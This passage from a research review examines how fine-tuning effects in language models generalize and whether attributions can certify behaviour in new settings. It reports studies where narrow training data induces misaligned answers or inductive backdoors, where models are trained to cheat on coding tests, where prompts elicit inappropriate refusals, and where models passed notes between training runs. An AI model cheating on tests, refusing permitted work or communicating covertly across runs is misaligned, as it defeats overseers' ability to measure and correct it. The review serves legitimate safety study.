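where the gradient describes how sensitive the answer is to the activation. Li and colleagues kept the 400 highest-scoring connections, whose parts were enough to preserve at least 90% of the models' performance. Patching these connections directly also harmed performance much more than patching the same number of random ones, so the approximation seems to have found parts that the models really use.

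The important connections were concentrated in a few layers, but these were often not the layers whose attention had changed most. Li and colleagues describe the relationship between change and importance as weak. A researcher who looked for the effects of fine-tuning where the model had changed most would therefore often have chosen the wrong layers.

However, the two measures capture different things, so some disagreement was likely. Attribution patching compares two inputs to the fine-tuned model and finds the parts that process the relevant information. Some of those parts may have worked in much the same way before fine-tuning, so their high scores show that the model needs them, not that fine-tuning changed them in an important way. To test whether a change matters, a researcher has to put the starting model's version of a part into the fine-tuned model, or the other way round, as Zhou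 did with the late layers.

Li and colleagues also found that fine-tuning a model on one task tended to harm its performance on another more when the two tasks relied on many of the same parts of the model. Freezing those shared parts and fine-tuning only the rest on the first task recovered some of the lost performance on the second, so changes to the shared parts probably caused some of the harm.

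## Do attributions made in one setting hold in another?

Even when factors are separable, their effects can shrink, reverse or change order in a new setting. To predict an effect there, researchers need a rule that links it to effects they have already measured.

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?*, tested several such rules. (This study is separate from Zhou's experiments on early and late layers.) They gave models a short statement about a person, such as "You accept moderate risk", followed by a question with two possible answers. They measured an attribute's effect as the change in the log-odds of the first answer when one value of the attribute replaced another. They did this for 57 attributes on three kinds of question (opinions, decisions and social judgments) in seven pairs of open models, each made up of a pre-trained model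 and a further-trained version of it.

If x is an effect in the pre-trained model and y is the same effect after training, every rule has the form

y = g·x

and the rules differ in what the multiplier g can depend on.

| Rule | Multiplier g | Numbers to fit |
|---|---|---|
| Shared | The same for every effect | 1 |
| Additive | A constant, plus a term for the attribute, plus a term for the kind of question | 59 |
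| Separate | A different one for each combination of attribute and kind of question | 171 |

Under the shared rule, training multiplies every effect by the same factor, g, so the effects keep their ranking by absolute size and, if g is positive, their signs. Under the additive rule, the multiplier can depend on both the attribute and the kind of question, but the influence of one doesn't depend on the other. The separate rule allows any interaction between them.

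Each rule contains the one above it as a special case, so the separate rule always fits the data used to fit it at least as well as the others do. Zhou and colleagues therefore fitted the multipliers on 181 questions and tested them on 45 new ones. The table shows the improvement over the shared rule in points, where one point is 1% of the squared error from predicting that every effect is zero.

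| Model pair | One multiplier per attribute | Additive | Separate |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3 | 1.84 | 2.61 | 3.10 |
| Tülu | 1.65 | 1.82 | 2.11 |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.67 | 1.19 | 1.28 |
| Qwen3.5 | 0.32 | 0.81 | 1.13 |
| Qwen3 | 0.56 | 0.69 | 0.87 |
| Llama-3.1 | 0.83 | −0.38 | 0.07 |
| OLMo-2 | 0.17 | −0.19 | −0.02 |

The separate rule predicted best in five of the seven pairs. After allowing for uncertainty in the fitted multipliers and for the number of comparisons, its advantage over the shared rule was significant only in OLMo-3 and Qwen2.5. The advantage was also modest. In OLMo-3, the typical error fell from 1.054 to 1.010 in log-odds, so a single multiplier predicted almost as well. In the five pairs where the separate rule did best, the additive rule achieved 71–93% of the separate rule's improvement, so the interaction added little.

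A single multiplier can still be far off for a particular attribute. Supervised fine-tuning of OLMo-3 strengthened 157 of the 171 combinations, but it weakened the effect of gender on all three kinds of question.

### Reusing a rule with another model or prompt

The 45 new questions resemble the old ones, so the change of setting is mild. For a harder test, Zhou and colleagues took the separate multipliers from one pair of models and used them to predict effects in another, adjusting only their overall strength. In 40 of 42 transfers, the transferred multipliers predicted worse than a single multiplier fitted to the new pair. OLMo-3's own multipliers improved its predictions by 3.1 points, while transferred ones made them 1.8 points worse on average. Adding a second adjustable number, which made it possible to fit the new pair without using the transferred pattern, removed the significant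 losses but produced a median gain of only 0.03 points.

Multipliers can look very similar and still transfer badly. Suppose the multipliers for two attributes are 1.1 and 0.9 in one model, and 0.9 and 1.1 in another. Their cosine similarity is about 0.98 because all four multipliers are close to 1. But if we use the first pair to predict equal-sized effects in the second model, the squared error is about four times as large as with a single multiplier for both attributes. Zhou and colleagues found a similar pattern when they compared multipliers fitted under different prompts. The correlations were between 0.97 and 0.99 before they subtracted the average multiplier, and between 0.15 and 0.63 afterwards.

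Some changes to the prompt mattered more than others. After a change of wording, newly fitted multipliers beat the old ones in all six pairs tested. When only the worked examples in the prompt changed, the old multipliers still did better than a single multiplier in four of the six pairs. In the pre-trained models, a trait placed inside a full description of a person kept only 2–10% of the effect it had alone.

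Influence scores for training examples also carried over better to new questions than to new models. But the persona study measured choices between two fixed answers, and its rules use multipliers, which can't predict an effect that was zero before fine-tuning. The misaligned answers that classroom phrases brought out after training on educational insecure code may be an effect of this kind.

### Transfer between tasks

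Moving to a different task is a larger change of setting. In *Latent Traits and Cross-Task Transfer*, Krishna, Naik and colleagues (2025) used LoRA to fine-tune Llama 3.2 3B separately on nine data sets and tested each resulting model on ten tasks. The table shows some of their results as percentages of correct answers. GSM8K consists of school maths problems, Goat of arithmetic with large numbers, Flipkart of product reviews and IMDB of film reviews.

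| Fine-tuned on | GSM8K | Goat | Code | Flipkart | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 9.8 | 6.4 | 21.6 | 63.6 | 51.5 |
| Maths problems | 45.0 | 5.4 | 20.5 | 46.1 | 49.7 |
| Goat | 13.4 | 24.7 | 21.7 | 57.9 | 53.0 |
| Code | 19.2 | 8.5 | 29.4 | 70.9 | 51.2 |
| Amazon reviews | 13.0 | 9.2 | 22.5 | 40.0 | 69.1 |
| Flipkart | 14.6 | 6.0 | 21.8 | 92.7 | 77.2 |

The subject of the training data predicts these results poorly. Training on Amazon reviews raised accuracy on film reviews by about 18 points and lowered it on Flipkart's product reviews by about 24, although all three tasks involve judging whether a review is favourable. Training on code helped with school maths more than training on arithmetic did, but training on maths slightly lowered the score for code.

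Krishna and colleagues summarized the results using principal component analysis, which looks for a few underlying patterns in a table of data. The first four components explained about 75% of the variance, and the researchers named them reasoning, sentiment, general language understanding and arithmetic with large numbers. However, the table had only 11 rows and ten columns, and four components would explain a similar share of the variance in a table of random numbers that size. The names may be useful descriptions, but the 75% is not evidence that the models have four underlying abilities.

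They then looked for hidden properties of the training data that could explain the surprising cells, such as answer length. The code data have long answers, as do the solutions to school maths problems, while Goat's answers are short. Later experiments in *InstructReplay* (2026) support this explanation. Models fine-tuned on 9,600 question–answer pairs lost 35 points on average on tests that required them to write an answer, but no more than three points on a multiple-choice test scored by the likelihood of each option. Across 60 fine-tuned models, those whose answers had shortened more also tended to lose more accuracy. Some of the apparent loss of skill may therefore come from a habit of answering briefly.

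Class balance is another possible explanation. About 81% of Flipkart's reviews are positive. When Krishna and colleagues retrained with negative reviews making up half the data, accuracy on film reviews fell from 77.2% to 57.8%. This is stronger evidence than the comparison of answer lengths, because they changed the balance deliberately and kept the task the same. They also suggest that training on reviews teaches the model to detect grammatical cues that help it interpret maths problems. But with nine models and so many properties to compare, one could probably find a plausible explanation for each unexpected result.

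### The geometry of spillover

Awasthi, Gupta and colleagues, in *Local Edits, Global Spillover*, offer a mathematical reason why training on a few examples should change answers elsewhere at all. They define fine-tuning spillover as half the average squared change in the model's outputs over a chosen set of evaluation inputs:

spillover = ½ E‖f(x; θ_new) − f(x; θ₀)‖²

Here θ₀ and θ_new are the weights before and after fine-tuning. The definition includes every change in the outputs, whether harmful, harmless or welcome.

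If the weights move only a little, gradient descent moves them almost entirely along combinations of the initial gradients of the model's outputs on the fine-tuning examples. Awasthi and colleagues call the set of these combinations the tangent space. Moving the weights one unit in a direction within this space changes the evaluation outputs by some root-mean-square amount. The tangent-space overlap, γ, is the smallest such amount across all directions in the space.

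For a linear model, the main result then takes two steps. Let r be the total size of the errors on the fine-tuning examples before training, and let σ be the largest change in those outputs that one unit of movement can cause. To remove the errors, the weights must move by at least r/σ. Each unit of movement changes the evaluation outputs by at least γ. Therefore

spillover ≥ ½(γr/σ)²

Suppose a linear model has two weights, and we want to raise its output on the input (1, 0) by 1. Gradient descent raises the first weight by 1 and leaves the second unchanged. On the input (0.5, 1), the output rises by 0.5, so the spillover is 0.125, which equals the bound with γ = 0.5 and r = σ = 1. On (0, 1), the output does not change. On (5, 10), which is much further from the training example, the output rises by 5. Fine-tuning can change the output on evaluation inputs that do not resemble the training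 example, as long as the output depends on the weights that training changed.

Awasthi and colleagues prove a similar bound, with a smaller constant, for nonlinear models. The proof assumes squared-error loss, gradient descent that fits the examples, and far fewer examples than weights. It also assumes that the gradients at the examples are clearly distinct and, as in kernel behaviour, barely change during training. Fine-tuning a language model usually uses a different loss and the Adam optimizer. The bound also weakens as the data set grows, because γ is the minimum over all directions in the tangent space. With 6,000 examples of insecure code, the bound could easily be close to zero, which would be consistent with any amount of spillover.

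Their experiments used linear models, two-layer networks and a model with a single attention layer. Spillover closely followed the overlap. Penalizing weight changes made the weights move less but left substantial spillover where the overlap was large. Spillover also grew as the evaluation inputs moved further from the training inputs. This is less surprising because the researchers made the inputs more distant by making them larger, and a linear model's output changes more on a larger input. They acknowledge that the explanation still needs testing on language models.

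### Narrow data with narrow or broad effects

*Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (Betley, Cocola and colleagues, 2025) reports one of the cases that Awasthi and colleagues hope to explain. A model fine-tuned to use archaic names for birds took on a broader 19th-century persona and changed its answers to questions unrelated to birds. A researcher might use the geometric bound to predict some change outside the subject of birds, but it would not help her predict the 19th-century persona.

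*Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* describes a change that spreads much less widely. In its privacy experiment, the training examples recommend keeping or sharing data where appropriate, such as preserving research data so others can check the results. The test questions concern data that need more care, such as personal information from users of a mobile app. Another experiment trains on choosing farm animals by sex and tests fairness between men and women. The third trains on factual accounts of dangerous acts and tests advice about physical safety.

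The researchers fine-tuned four models of 3 to 8 billion parameters on 1,000 examples for each subject. The share of misaligned answers rose from 0.6–3.4% to 29.2–51.1% on gender equality and from 0.2–2.4% to 11.9–31.2% on privacy. The effect on physical safety was smaller in the two Llama models, which already gave many misaligned answers. On the eight questions from the insecure-code experiments, no model gave more than 2% misaligned answers, so a developer who relied on those questions would have missed the problem.

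The same fine-tuning can have opposite effects on different subjects. Training Llama-3-8B on the privacy data raised misalignment on privacy questions from 2.2% to 28.2% but lowered it on physical-safety questions from 20.9% to 10.4%.

The researchers propose that this happens because the model's internal states for the training and test questions are already similar before fine-tuning, so a change to the weights shifts both in nearly the same way. To test this, they subtracted a multiple of the test questions' average state from the training questions' states during fine-tuning. In most cases this substantially reduced misalignment. The models still learned most of the training data. Their loss fell from 3.99 to 1.32, compared with 0.94 after ordinary fine-tuning. The slightly weaker learning could account for part of the reduction in misalignment.

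The researchers wrote the test questions to mirror the training examples, which makes the effect easier to produce than with ordinary questions. Rewording the questions reduced the effect but did not eliminate it. The researchers also found 391 examples in Dolly, a public data set, that ask the model to choose between options, such as which vehicles to avoid if one doesn't want a flat tyre. Training on these examples produced more unfair answers about groups of people, such as which job applicants to avoid, than training on 391 random examples from Dolly. The researchers wrote these test questions to match the training examples too.

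A developer who knows which subject is at risk can fix the problem with a small amount of data, but it is hard to identify that subject in advance. Adding 50 good answers about privacy to the training data returned misalignment on that subject to its original level, while adding up to 4,000 general safety examples did not reliably reduce it.

The training prompt also affects how far a behaviour spreads. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned 120 models on four behaviours, such as mentioning goblins or cheating on coding tests, under 15 different system prompts. They measured narrowness as the rate of the behaviour under the training prompt minus its average rate under other prompts. Before fine-tuning, they measured how far each prompt moved the model's internal states from those of its default persona. Behaviours learned under more distant prompts tended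 to stay narrower, with a correlation of 0.72 for Qwen3-4B and 0.59 for Llama-3.1-8B. This could help explain why an unusual prompt during training can tie a behaviour to particular cues.

To test whether the correlation was causal, Zhao and colleagues trained a model to answer under a "playful" prompt as it would by default. This reduced the distance from 0.0221 to 0.0014, and when the model later learned to cheat on coding tests, the narrowness of that behaviour fell from 18.5 points to about zero. But distance can't be the whole explanation, because a different preparatory stage left it at 0.0211 and still reduced the narrowness of another behaviour (confirming users' wrong answers) from 26.0 points to 16.9.

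### Searching for side effects

If a developer doesn't know which settings are at risk, she can automate the search. Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026), in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, built a procedure that compares a model before and after a change:

1. Group a large bank of prompts by subject, and have both models answer each prompt.
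2. For each group, show a language model about 20 pairs of answers and ask it to describe how the two models differ.
3. Give the description to a second language model, along with new answers from the same group, and have it score which model each answer matches better. It does not know which model wrote the answer.
4. Keep the description only if these scores separate the two models better than chance, after a correction that limits the expected share of false discoveries to 5%.

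Without the correction, a search that tests 135 descriptions would produce several false discoveries by chance. To check that the procedure works, Pope and colleagues secretly instructed one copy of a model to adopt a persona, in separate runs for 36 personas. In every run, at least one group of prompts led to a description of the persona, and on average 65% of the groups did.

They then applied the procedure to three real changes to models. Reasoning distillation trained a Llama model on DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning. Knowledge editing changed ten facts directly in a model's weights, and unlearning fine-tuned a model to forget Harry Potter. The table shows how many descriptions passed the test, averaged over three runs.

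| Change | Personality prompts (of 135) | BOLD, prompts about bias (of 50) | TruthfulQA (of 15) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning distillation | 108 | 25.3 | 12.7 |
| Knowledge editing | 41 | 37.3 | 12.7 |
| Unlearning | 0 | 10.0 | 0.7 |

Distillation produced more confirmed differences than editing on the personality prompts but fewer on BOLD, so their ranking depends on the prompts. Some differences would have been hard to guess. For example, the edited model's output often drifted into politics in Albania, Belarus or the Soviet Union, probably because one of the edited facts concerned Tirana, Albania's capital. A conventional test based on the probabilities of "yes" and "no" had shown almost no change in that model.

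A description that passes helps tell the models apart, but it may combine several claims, some of which may be inaccurate. Some differences were also slight. For the unlearned model on BOLD, the second language model would rank a matching answer above a non-matching one only 59% of the time, where chance is 50%. The procedure covers typical answers to the chosen prompts, so it may miss rare failures and any behaviour those prompts do not bring out.

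*Chunky Post-Training* (2026) reports a similar search for behaviours that models use in the wrong context. Of the prompts the search produced to elicit inappropriate refusals, 100% did so with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 1% with Claude Opus 4.5. Because these prompts were chosen to cause failures, the percentages don't estimate how often users would see one.

### Forecasts made before the test

These studies differ in how much the researchers decided before seeing the results. Krishna and colleagues developed their explanations after the table of results was complete. Pope and colleagues also began with models that were already trained, but they tested each description on answers that were not used to write it. Zhao and colleagues measured distances before fine-tuning and then calculated how well the distances matched the outcomes, but they did not predict outcomes for new prompts.

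The study of context confusion predicted where misalignment would appear, since the researchers chose the vulnerable subject and wrote the questions before training, but it did not predict the rate. Zhou and colleagues predicted sizes as well as signs. They also settled on one new prompt format before using it to collect any data from OLMo-3 and Tülu, and again found that newly fitted multipliers worked better than reused ones.

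*From Data to Behavior* (2026) sets out the more ambitious task of estimating what unintended behaviour training will cause, using only the data set and the starting model. In *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026) tested forecasts of this kind. For each of 24 traits, such as cooperation or power-seeking, they fine-tuned three models on 50 demonstrations of that trait, measured the change in the other 23, and compared the changes with several forecasts.

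| Basis for the forecast | Rank correlation with the actual changes |
|---|---|
| The same fine-tuning on the other models | 0.71 |
| A system prompt asking the same model for the trait | 0.58 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, with the best set of instructions | 0.35 |
| Correlations between similar traits in people | 0.32 |
| The reverse effect, of the second trait on the first | 0.18 |

Claude forecast the results from descriptions of the tests, without seeing any results. Its forecasts were better than chance but worse than a quick experiment with a system prompt. Knowledge of human psychology was sometimes misleading. For example, fine-tuning for cooperation made the models more willing to comply with harmful requests and less agreeable, whereas correlations in humans would suggest the opposite. Hunter and colleagues ran each combination only once, so some of the disagreement between forecasts and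 results is probably noise.

The best forecast requires fine-tuning other models first and depends on the new model responding as they did. Responses can differ even between stages of a single model's pre-training. In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026), the same insecure-code fine-tuning made some saved versions of a model more misaligned and others slightly safer, and the effect switched direction repeatedly as pre-training went on.

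## Can an attribution certify behaviour in a new setting?

A forecast can be useful even if it is often wrong, but a certificate has to hold whenever its stated assumptions do. A developer would most like to have one for a setting that she cannot safely test, such as an agent's work on other people's computer systems. Suppose she has measured how her data and her training intervention affect the rate of harmful answers in ordinary tests, and wants to use those effects to certify the finished model for the new setting. Her argument has three premises:

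1. Measurement: the effects she measured in the tested settings are correct.
2. Combination: the effects combine by a known rule, such as addition in log-odds.
3. Transfer: the effects and the rule are the same in the new setting, or differ from the old ones in a known way.

If the premises are true, she can calculate the rate in the new setting, so the certificate is as reliable as her evidence for the premises.

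The measurement premise is the easiest to support, because more seeds and more test prompts reduce random error. But combining several measurements also combines their errors. If the effects add, the predicted rate for the model with both factors is Y10 + Y01 − Y00. With n seeds per cell and a variance of s² between seeds, this prediction has a variance of 3s²/n. For a standard deviation of 5 points and three seeds per cell, its standard error is 5 points. Testing three training runs of the model with both factors would give a standard error of 2.9 points, so the prediction is less precise than a direct test even if the effects add exactly. More seeds also can't correct for a judge that consistently misses one kind of harmful answer.

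### Two models with the same test results

No amount of testing in the old setting can establish the other two premises. In the invented four-run example, the rates on ordinary questions are 2%, 40%, 2% and 5%. Suppose the new setting uses the same questions with added phrases about preparing for a class, and the developer has tested all the models there except the one trained with both factors. Training with both factors could have produced either of two models, M and N.

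| Training | Ordinary questions | With classroom phrases |
|---|---|---|
| Neither factor | 2% | 2% |
| Data only | 40% | 30% |
| Intervention only | 2% | 2% |
| Both, if the result is M | 5% | 4% |
| Both, if the result is N | 5% | 60% |

The difference between the two possibilities is

rate with N − rate with M = 56 × d × v × c

where d, v and c are 1 if the data, the intervention and the classroom phrases are present, and 0 if they are absent. The product is zero in seven of the eight combinations, and those are the seven that she has tested. Testing them with more seeds or more questions would make the seven rates more precise, but it would not tell her whether the remaining one is 4% or 60%. Training can produce milder versions of N, as Dubiński and colleagues found when classroom phrases brought out misaligned answers.

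*SIFT* (Mohammad, Shammo and colleagues, 2026) proves a related result about detectors that judge whether a model's written reasoning reflects how it reached its answer. Many of these detectors change something, such as a step in the reasoning, and observe how the answer responds. If the written reasoning drives the answer in one model but not in another, and both models respond identically to every such change, no detector of this type can tell them apart. The theorem leaves open whether a detector that reads the model's internal states could do so. M and N must also differ somewhere in their weights, but a developer who relied on an internal sign of the difference would need evidence that the sign means the same thing in the new setting.

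One could object that this argument would rule out learning anything from experience, since any regularity might fail in the next case. N seems less likely than M because it needs a special response to classroom phrases, and that is a fair reason to expect a rate nearer to 4% than to 60%. To certify the behaviour, though, the developer has to state an assumption that excludes N or estimate how often training produces models like N.

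### Knowing that the effects are separable

Separability would exclude M as well as N, since the two factors interact strongly in both cases. To see what separability can do, suppose instead that the rates on ordinary questions are 10% with neither factor, 30% with the data only, 5% with the intervention only and 25% with both. The data add 20 points, the intervention subtracts 5, and there is no interaction.

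If the developer knows that the effects also add in the new setting, and the three simpler models give 10%, 60% and 15% there, the model with both factors must give 60 + 15 − 10 = 65%. Separability is the premise about how the effects combine, so the developer doesn't need to measure that model.

But if she has tested nothing in the new setting, the rates there could be 10%, 30%, 5% and 25% again, or 10%, 60%, 15% and 65%. The effects add in both cases, so she can't tell from separability whether the last rate is 25% or 65%. She still has no support for the transfer premise. The number of models she has to test in the new setting depends on how much she is willing to assume.

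| Assumption about the new setting | Models to test there before predicting the one with both factors |
|---|---|
| The effects add and keep their old sizes | One, with neither factor |
| The effects add, but their sizes may differ | The three simpler models |
| The interaction may have any size | No number of other models is enough |

The assumption in the top row requires that neither factor interacts with the setting, and the persona study and the classroom phrases both provided counterexamples. If the assumption held, a single easy test would be enough.

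### Carrying an old interaction over

In the original example, the factors do interact, so the developer needs a different rule. The three simpler models gave 2%, 30% and 2% with classroom phrases. The table shows what several rules predict for the model with both factors.

| Rule | Predicted rate |
|---|---|
| The effects add, with no interaction | 30% |
| The interaction is −35 points, as before | −5% |
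| The interaction in log-odds is the same as before | 3.3% |
| The intervention removes the same share of the increase caused by the data | 4.2% |

We can already reject additivity because it failed on ordinary questions. The other three rules exactly fit all four rates on those questions. One of them gives an impossible result in the new setting because the data do less harm there. With the first three rates at 2%, 30% and 2%, the interaction cannot be below −30 points, because an interaction of −30 points already brings the fourth rate to zero.

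The log-odds rule is easier to apply using odds. On ordinary questions, with the data present, the intervention lowered the odds of a harmful answer from 2/3 to 1/19, a factor of 3/38. In the new setting, the data alone give odds of 3/7. Multiplying these by 3/38 gives 9/266, or a rate of 3.3%. For the last rule, the intervention left 3 of the 38 percentage points that the data had added on ordinary questions. The same share of the 28 points that the data add in the new setting is 2.2 points. Adding this to the 2% rate without the data gives 4.2%.

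The two rules give similar rates, 3.3% and 4.2%, but this is not much reassurance because both assume that the intervention works about as well with classroom phrases as without them, which is what the developer needs to find out. The rate would be 30% if the phrases cancelled the intervention's effect, and 60% if training had produced N.

### From a bound on the interaction to an interval

She doesn't need to know the interaction exactly, however. Suppose she can justify the claim that, on the scale g, the interaction in the new setting lies between L and U. Then

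g(Y10) + g(Y01) − g(Y00) + L ≤ g(Y11) ≤ g(Y10) + g(Y01) − g(Y00) + U

where all the rates are from the new setting. In log-odds, the interaction on ordinary questions was about −2.5. If it lies between −3.5 and −1.5 with classroom phrases, the rate for the model with both factors is between 1.3% and 8.7%. The developer should widen this interval to allow for random error in the three measured rates.

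By the formula, to certify a rate below 10%, she must show that the interaction is below −1.35, which means that the intervention cuts the odds of a harmful answer to less than 26% of what they would otherwise be. A single measurement of −2.5 in another setting does not establish this, because it doesn't show how much the interaction varies between settings.

Measurements in many settings could provide that information. If she measures the interaction in 19 settings and draws a twentieth at random from the same population, each of the 20 is equally likely to have the weakest protective effect. The new setting therefore has a 1 in 20 chance of falling below the weakest of the other 19, which gives a lower bound with 95% confidence. Fewer settings give a much weaker guarantee. Glass and colleagues found interactions of 39 to 75 points in five models when they fine-tuned after a refusal edit.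 If a sixth model came from the same population, its interaction would have a one-in-three chance of falling outside that range.

This reasoning requires the new setting to be a random draw, but developers often worry about a new setting because it is unlike the others. For instance, an agent's first task with live internet access is not a random draw from a collection of chat prompts.

### Assuming how the settings differ

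A developer can sometimes say exactly how two settings differ. Suppose 90% of her test prompts were ordinary questions and 10% had classroom phrases, and that a finished model gave harmful answers to 1% of the ordinary questions and 20% of the others. The overall rate was 2.9%. If half of the prompts in the new setting have classroom phrases, the rate there will be 10.5%. In general,

new rate = average over the test prompts of w(x)h(x)

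where h(x) is the probability of a harmful answer to prompt x, and w(x) is the probability of that prompt in the new setting divided by its probability in the tests. In the example, the weight is 0.56 for ordinary questions and 5 for those with classroom phrases. Priye, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Available Guardrails*, list methods of this kind among the ways to extend statistical guarantees to a known change in inputs.

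For a finished model, one of the usual assumptions holds almost automatically. If the full prompt and the sampling procedure stay the same, so does the probability of each answer, whoever sends the prompt. It is harder to ensure that the tests included every kind of prompt found in the new setting. If the tests had no prompts with classroom phrases, the weight for those prompts would involve division by zero, and the test results would contain no information about them. Uneven weights also reduce the effective sample size. By a common rule of thumb, 300 prompts from the old mixture give only as much information as about 108 from the new one.

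Reweighting also works for attributions if the developer has tested all four models on every kind of prompt. When behaviour is measured as a rate, the interaction for a new mixture of prompts is the weighted average of the interactions for each kind. This does not hold for log-odds, because they are not a linear function of the rate.

If she does not know the new mixture, she may still be able to limit how different it is. Suppose at most a share ε of the new prompts come from outside the tested distribution, and the model's rate on the tested distribution is r. Even if it answers every one of the unfamiliar prompts harmfully, its rate in the new setting is at most

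(1 − ε)r + ε

With r = 2% and ε = 5%, the bound is 6.9%. To certify a rate of 3%, she would have to show that only about 1% of the new prompts are unfamiliar. The bound also holds for a model like N, because it does not depend on what the model does with the unfamiliar prompts.

### Transporting a causal effect

Judea Pearl and Elias Bareinboim developed a more general theory, called transportability, for applying the results of an experiment in one population to another. *Generalised Transportability via Causal Abstractions* (Felekis, Giampouras and colleagues, 2026) illustrates it with a respiratory therapy that doctors have tested in city hospitals and want to use in a rural region. The researcher draws a diagram of what causes what and marks the mechanisms that may differ between the two populations. She then uses a set of rules called the do-calculus either to derive a formula that calculates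 the effect in the new population from the old experiment and new observations, or to prove that no such formula exists.

In the simplest case, the two settings differ only in the make-up of their populations. Suppose the therapy raises the recovery rate by 20 points in younger patients and 5 points in older ones. If half of the city patients are younger, the average effect there is 12.5 points. If only a fifth of the rural patients are younger, the average effect there is 0.2 × 20 + 0.8 × 5 = 8 points. The calculation is valid if the effect in each age group is the same in both places.

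Replacing ages with kinds of prompt gives the reweighting rule again. Transportability is more demanding when the starting model changes, because training data can then affect behaviour differently, and the developer has to mark that mechanism in the diagram. Experiments on the old model no longer determine the effect in the new one, so she needs evidence from the new model. Paulo and colleagues found that the most influential examples often differ between models, which suggests that she should not leave out this mark. The diagram shows her which assumption a prediction needs, but it isn't evidence that the assumption is true.

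The do-calculus gives only a yes-or-no answer, which is of little help in two common situations. An unmeasured factor, such as income, may influence both who receives the therapy and who recovers, so no formula exists, or there may be no observations from the new population. Felekis and colleagues try to give a range for the effect in both cases. They look for a single map that turns the old causal model into the new one by changing only the mechanisms that may have shifted. If an exact map exists, it transfers every effect. Otherwise, they choose the map with the smallest worst-case error over all new populations within a chosen distance of the old one, and convert that error into an interval for the effect.

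Such intervals come from a limit on how much a mechanism can change. Suppose each unit of a treatment raises an outcome by 2 in the old population, and this effect can differ by at most 0.5 in the new one. The new effect is then between 1.5 and 2.5, or between 1.5 and 2 if we also know that it cannot have become stronger. Felekis and colleagues similarly let the user declare the direction of the expected shift. On simulated data and one ecological data set, their intervals contained the true effect when the chosen distance was large enough for the actual shift. Intervals that used the direction were several times narrower, and sometimes they were the only ones narrow enough to be informative.

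The guarantee depends on that distance, which the user has to choose. The practical algorithm also assumes linear mechanisms with added noise and a known causal graph. Nobody has such a graph for how 6,000 coding examples change a language model's answers about philosophy, so the method is better seen as an example of what a certificate would have to contain than as a tool developers could use now.

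### Certified influence scores

Some attributions already come with certificates, but for a different quantity. Li, Li and Chen (2025), in *Natural Geometry of Robust Data Attribution*, calculate an interval for an influence score instead of a single number. The interval is meant to contain the score for every training distribution within a distance ε of the actual data. They use the Wasserstein distance, the least average distance by which one would have to move the examples to turn one distribution into the other. For models with a single best solution, the interval is

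score ± εL

where L measures how sharply the score responds to such changes. The formula leaves out terms of order ε², so it is accurate only for small changes.

If one example's score is certain to stay between 4 and 6 under small changes in the data, and another's between 2.5 and 3.5, those changes can't reverse their order. Li, Li and Chen tried to certify such orderings for ResNet-18, an image classifier. They couldn't certify the order of any pair when they used ordinary distances between the images' internal features. The intervals were too wide because the scores respond very strongly to changes along directions in which the features hardly vary. When they measured distance relative to how much the features vary in each direction, they could certify 68.7% of the pairs.

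The improvement comes partly from changing what counts as a small perturbation. A shift along a direction with little variation may be small by the ordinary measure but large by the new one, and then the second certificate doesn't cover it. The new measure may well be more sensible, but the two percentages apply to different sets of possible training data.

More importantly for fine-tuning, the certificate shows how stable the attribution score is, but it does not bound the model's rate of harmful answers after training, even on the tested prompts. Two redundant examples could each have a certified score of zero, although removing both would eliminate the behaviour. For neural networks, Li, Li and Chen apply their method to TRAK, which replaces the network with a linear approximation around its trained weights. If retraining on slightly different data would lead to a quite different solution,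 the approximation can't predict that solution.

The interval also doesn't account for a new setting, because it allows for changes in the training data but keeps the test input fixed. To get attribution scores for an agent's behaviour on the live internet, a developer would need test inputs from there, and if she had them, she could also run the model on them.

### Testing the new setting directly

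Direct testing avoids most of these assumptions. Suppose she draws 300 prompts independently from the new setting and the model gives no harmful answers. If its true rate were u, the chance of this result would be (1 − u)³⁰⁰. Setting this equal to 5% gives

u = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) = 0.99%

so she can state with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%. The calculation doesn't require separable effects, a causal diagram or any idea of why the model behaves as it does. To bring the bound down to 1 in 10,000, she would need nearly 30,000 prompts without a failure.

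The bound applies only to the distribution she drew the prompts from, so three hundred answers to eight fixed questions would give no bound for a ninth. The answers also have to be independent, which is less certain for agents than for chat models. Mediafax's *OpenAI dezvăluie șase noi incidente de siguranță AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI found models using an internal software store to pass notes between separate training runs. OpenAI warned that such communication could undermine the assumption that training and evaluation examples are independent.

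The test also covers only one finished model. To certify a training recipe, the developer needs a whole training run for each independent trial. After seven successful runs with different seeds, the 95% upper bound on the share of runs that would fail is still 35%. Direct testing is therefore an expensive way to learn what a data set or an intervention will do the next time someone uses it, which is the question attribution addresses.

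Certifying many settings separately takes more data, especially if the model only just meets the standard. Priye and colleagues study selective predictors, which answer only when a score suggests the answer is reliable and otherwise pass the case on, perhaps to a person. They calculate how many answered examples are needed for an 80% chance of certifying an error rate of at most 10%.

| Groups certified together | True error rate | Answered examples per group |
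|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 179 |
| 50 | 5% | 450 |
| 50 | 9% | 13,407 |

These figures all allow a 5% chance of issuing any false certificate. Going from one group to fifty multiplies the number of examples required by about 2.5, but raising the true error rate from 5% to 9% multiplies it by about 30. The guarantee also requires independent examples from a distribution that the developer fixes before sampling. If users later send prompts from a different distribution, the guarantee no longer applies unless the developer adds an assumption such as known reweighting.

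Selective prediction can provide some protection against a change of setting, because the predictor can decline to judge unfamiliar cases. Mohammad and colleagues tried this with SIFT, their detector of unfaithful reasoning. They prove that, in the limit of large samples, the error rate among the cases SIFT judges stays within a bound. To maintain this guarantee in their tests, SIFT had to abstain on 51% of the cases, far more than they planned. When both methods judged the same 70% of cases, SIFT was not significantly better than a simple combination of detectors.

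These experiments also suggest that a change of setting may not be the main difficulty. More than 80% of the instability in the detectors' verdicts came from random seeds, which would have been a problem in the original setting too. However, one existing detector fell to chance level when the reasoning was in another language.

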